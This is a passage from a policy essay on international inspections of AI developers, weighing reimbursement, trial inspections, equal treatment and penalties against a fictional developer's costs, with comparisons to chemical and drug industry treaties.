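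This works well against a company that wants an exception for itself, but not against a whole industry that prefers weak rules. Drug companies would gladly have given each other the right to refuse routine visits. Anthropic's draft bill would likewise have set the same high bar for blocking any developer's models, so its equal treatment of developers is little evidence that the bar was right. In such cases governments need engineers who can judge the evidence without relying on any of the companies.

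### Changing the calculation

Reimbursing a company helps most if the payment covers its largest costs. Reimbursing the fictional developer's staff time would save it $2 million a year, while inspecting the model during final testing instead of afterwards could avoid most of the $20 million cost of delay. If the state paid the first $360 million of any loss from a leak, the expected cost of leaks would fall by 2% of that, or $7.2 million. A fund financed by developers would protect each of them from a ruinous loss in a single year, but it would save them nothing on average because their contributions would have to cover the payments.

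Trial inspections can change a company's estimate of the risk, but a few clean trials would not prove that the risk is low. Even if every inspection had a 2% chance of a leak, there would be an 87% chance of no leaks in seven trials like the chemical industry's. It would take about 150 clean inspections to show with 95% confidence that the risk was below 2%, and some leaks might take years to come to light. Trials are better at finding practical faults, such as a substitute that doesn't convince anybody or a screen that someone forgot to cover. Developers could begin with an old model whose methods they no longer mind revealing. They should also help design the trials, as chemical companies did. CSIS, a Washington think tank, later recruited more than a dozen senior scientists and managers from the drug and biotechnology industries to plan trial inspections, which suggests that even a reluctant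 industry will help if asked.

Equal treatment has the largest effect in the fictional developer's table, where it turns a loss of $40 million into a gain of $17 million. The treaty could delay all inspections until inspectors were ready to visit the leading developers in both the United States and China. Equal treatment means that two companies doing similar work should have to show similar evidence, whatever their nationality or political connections. The burden could still differ between a company with 200 chips and one with 50,000.

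Penalties can persuade a company to accept inspection even if it would still prefer to be exempt. If exclusion from members' markets cost the developer more than $40 million a year, it would be better off accepting inspectors even if its rivals escaped them. The chemical treaty's trade restrictions worked this way, and so did the American threat to ban trading in Chinese companies' shares. Members might not dare to exclude a developer whose models their own businesses depended on, so the treaty should also provide for smaller penalties that governments would use.

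One option is to fine companies for obstruction, but the fine should apply only when a company withholds evidence and refuses to offer a workable substitute that it has available. If inspectors could fine a company for every secrecy claim they rejected, the company might hand over valuable methods just to avoid a dispute.
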